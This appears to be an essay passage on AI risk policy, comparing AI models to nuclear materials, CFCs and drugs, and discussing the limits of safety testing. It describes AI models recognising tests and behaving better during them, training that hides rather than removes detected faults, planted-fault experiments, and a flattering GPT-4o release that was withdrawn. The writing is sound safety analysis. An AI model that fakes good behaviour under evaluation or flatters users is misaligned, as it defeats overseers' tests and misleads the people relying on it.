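Restricting a hazard to a few owners works if others cannot easily make it and the owners can recall it. Controls on nuclear weapons rely on enriched uranium being hard to get. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that models anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. Strict control would require licenses for new models and perhaps limits on published research. They instead favor screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals, schools and power companies find their own security flaws.

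Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done little of this, because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They also accept that a short delay can help defenders prepare. OpenAI used this approach when it gave the less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security professionals.

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI began to do with a flattering version of GPT-4o within three days of releasing it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In this respect, a downloaded model is more like a released CFC than an X-ray tube. In their earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor supported releasing downloadable models to promote competition and defense, but acknowledged that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

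### Where the comparison breaks

CFC-12 behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing it, but an AI model may recognize a test and behave better during it, which makes a clean result weaker evidence of safety. If a test catches 90% of dangerous models, a clean result normally cuts the odds that a model is dangerous to a tenth of what they were. If a dangerous model recognizes half of such tests and behaves well in those, the chance of catching it falls to 45%, and a clean result cuts the odds only to 55% of what they were.

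Developers also train models to do better on the tests they fail. This training might remove the failures that the tests detect while leaving the model about as dangerous. A drug company cannot do the same with the symptoms that appeared in a trial and leave the drug just as toxic. Alexander notes that nobody knows in detail how training changes a model. A developer therefore needs some tests that play no part in training.

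In other ways a model is much easier to study than a chemical or a patient. Anthropic could restart exact copies of Mythos 5 partway through an attack and change only the evidence that its target was real. Levy needed a new cat for every experiment, and doctors cannot return a patient to the minute before cardiac arrest.

Researchers can also plant a fault in a model and test whether their methods find it. These experiments measure how often a search succeeds, at least for faults of that kind, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Hubinger wants more of them, particularly on models trained for long projects, so that developers can practice on a dangerous fault before one arises by accident.

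Hubinger has another reason to study models from the inside. A more capable model will probably be better at faking good behavior during a test, but he sees no clear reason why it should be better at not thinking about faking it. If Soares is right, however, the same research will also help developers build more powerful models.

Exact copies also have a drawback. Testing a drug on a thousand patients can reveal bad reactions that only some of them have, because patients differ. Copies of a model share the same faults, so a thousand clean runs are more like one patient passing a thousand examinations, and the results may not hold for the next release.
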